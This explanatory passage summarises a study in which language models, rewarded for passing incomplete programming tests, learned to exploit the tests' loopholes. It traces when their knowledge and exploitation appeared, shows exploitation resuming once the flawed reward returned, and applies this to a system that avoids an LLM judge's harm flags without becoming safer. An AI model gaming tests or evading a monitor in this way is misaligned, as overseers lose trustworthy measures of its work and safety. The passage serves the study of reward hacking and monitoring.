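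Strong optimisation can reverse the relationship between proxy and target. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models on programming problems, rewarding them for passing an incomplete set of tests with known loopholes. They used a complete set, kept out of training, to measure whether the programs worked. In the main experiment, the pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%, while the rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 of training and then fell to 12%.

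The researchers also questioned the model during training about fixed examples of programs. It could tell whether a program was correct from about step 27, predict what the incomplete tests would accept from about step 47, and explain how to exploit them from about step 103. It began exploiting them frequently only at about step 164. Some versions of the model scored high on all three abilities while exploiting the tests less than 5% of the time, but 20 steps later the rate was 37%. So if training on the proxy continues, a good result for one version doesn't show that the next version can be trusted.

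When the researchers corrected the reward by switching to the complete tests, exploitation fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. The model apparently kept its knowledge of the loopholes, since it could still explain them about as well as before. When the researchers brought back the incomplete tests, frequent exploitation resumed within 22 steps. The speed and scale of the effect may not carry over to other proxies, because the researchers had built the loopholes into the tests, and a model can exploit a test through a program more directly than it can exploit a judge through conversation.

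For the team in the worked example, the most worrying result of such training would be a system that avoids flags without becoming safer. Suppose the judge flags only 3% of a new system's transcripts, but experts would still call 10% harmful. The old recalibration gives a harm rate of 3.9%, which is 6.1 points too low. A check with 50 random reads would detect this error only about a third of the time, and the team would need about 180 reads for an 80% chance of detecting it. Nearly all of those reads would have to be of unflagged transcripts, but the cheapest reading plan for the old system sent only 4.2% of unflagged transcripts to experts.
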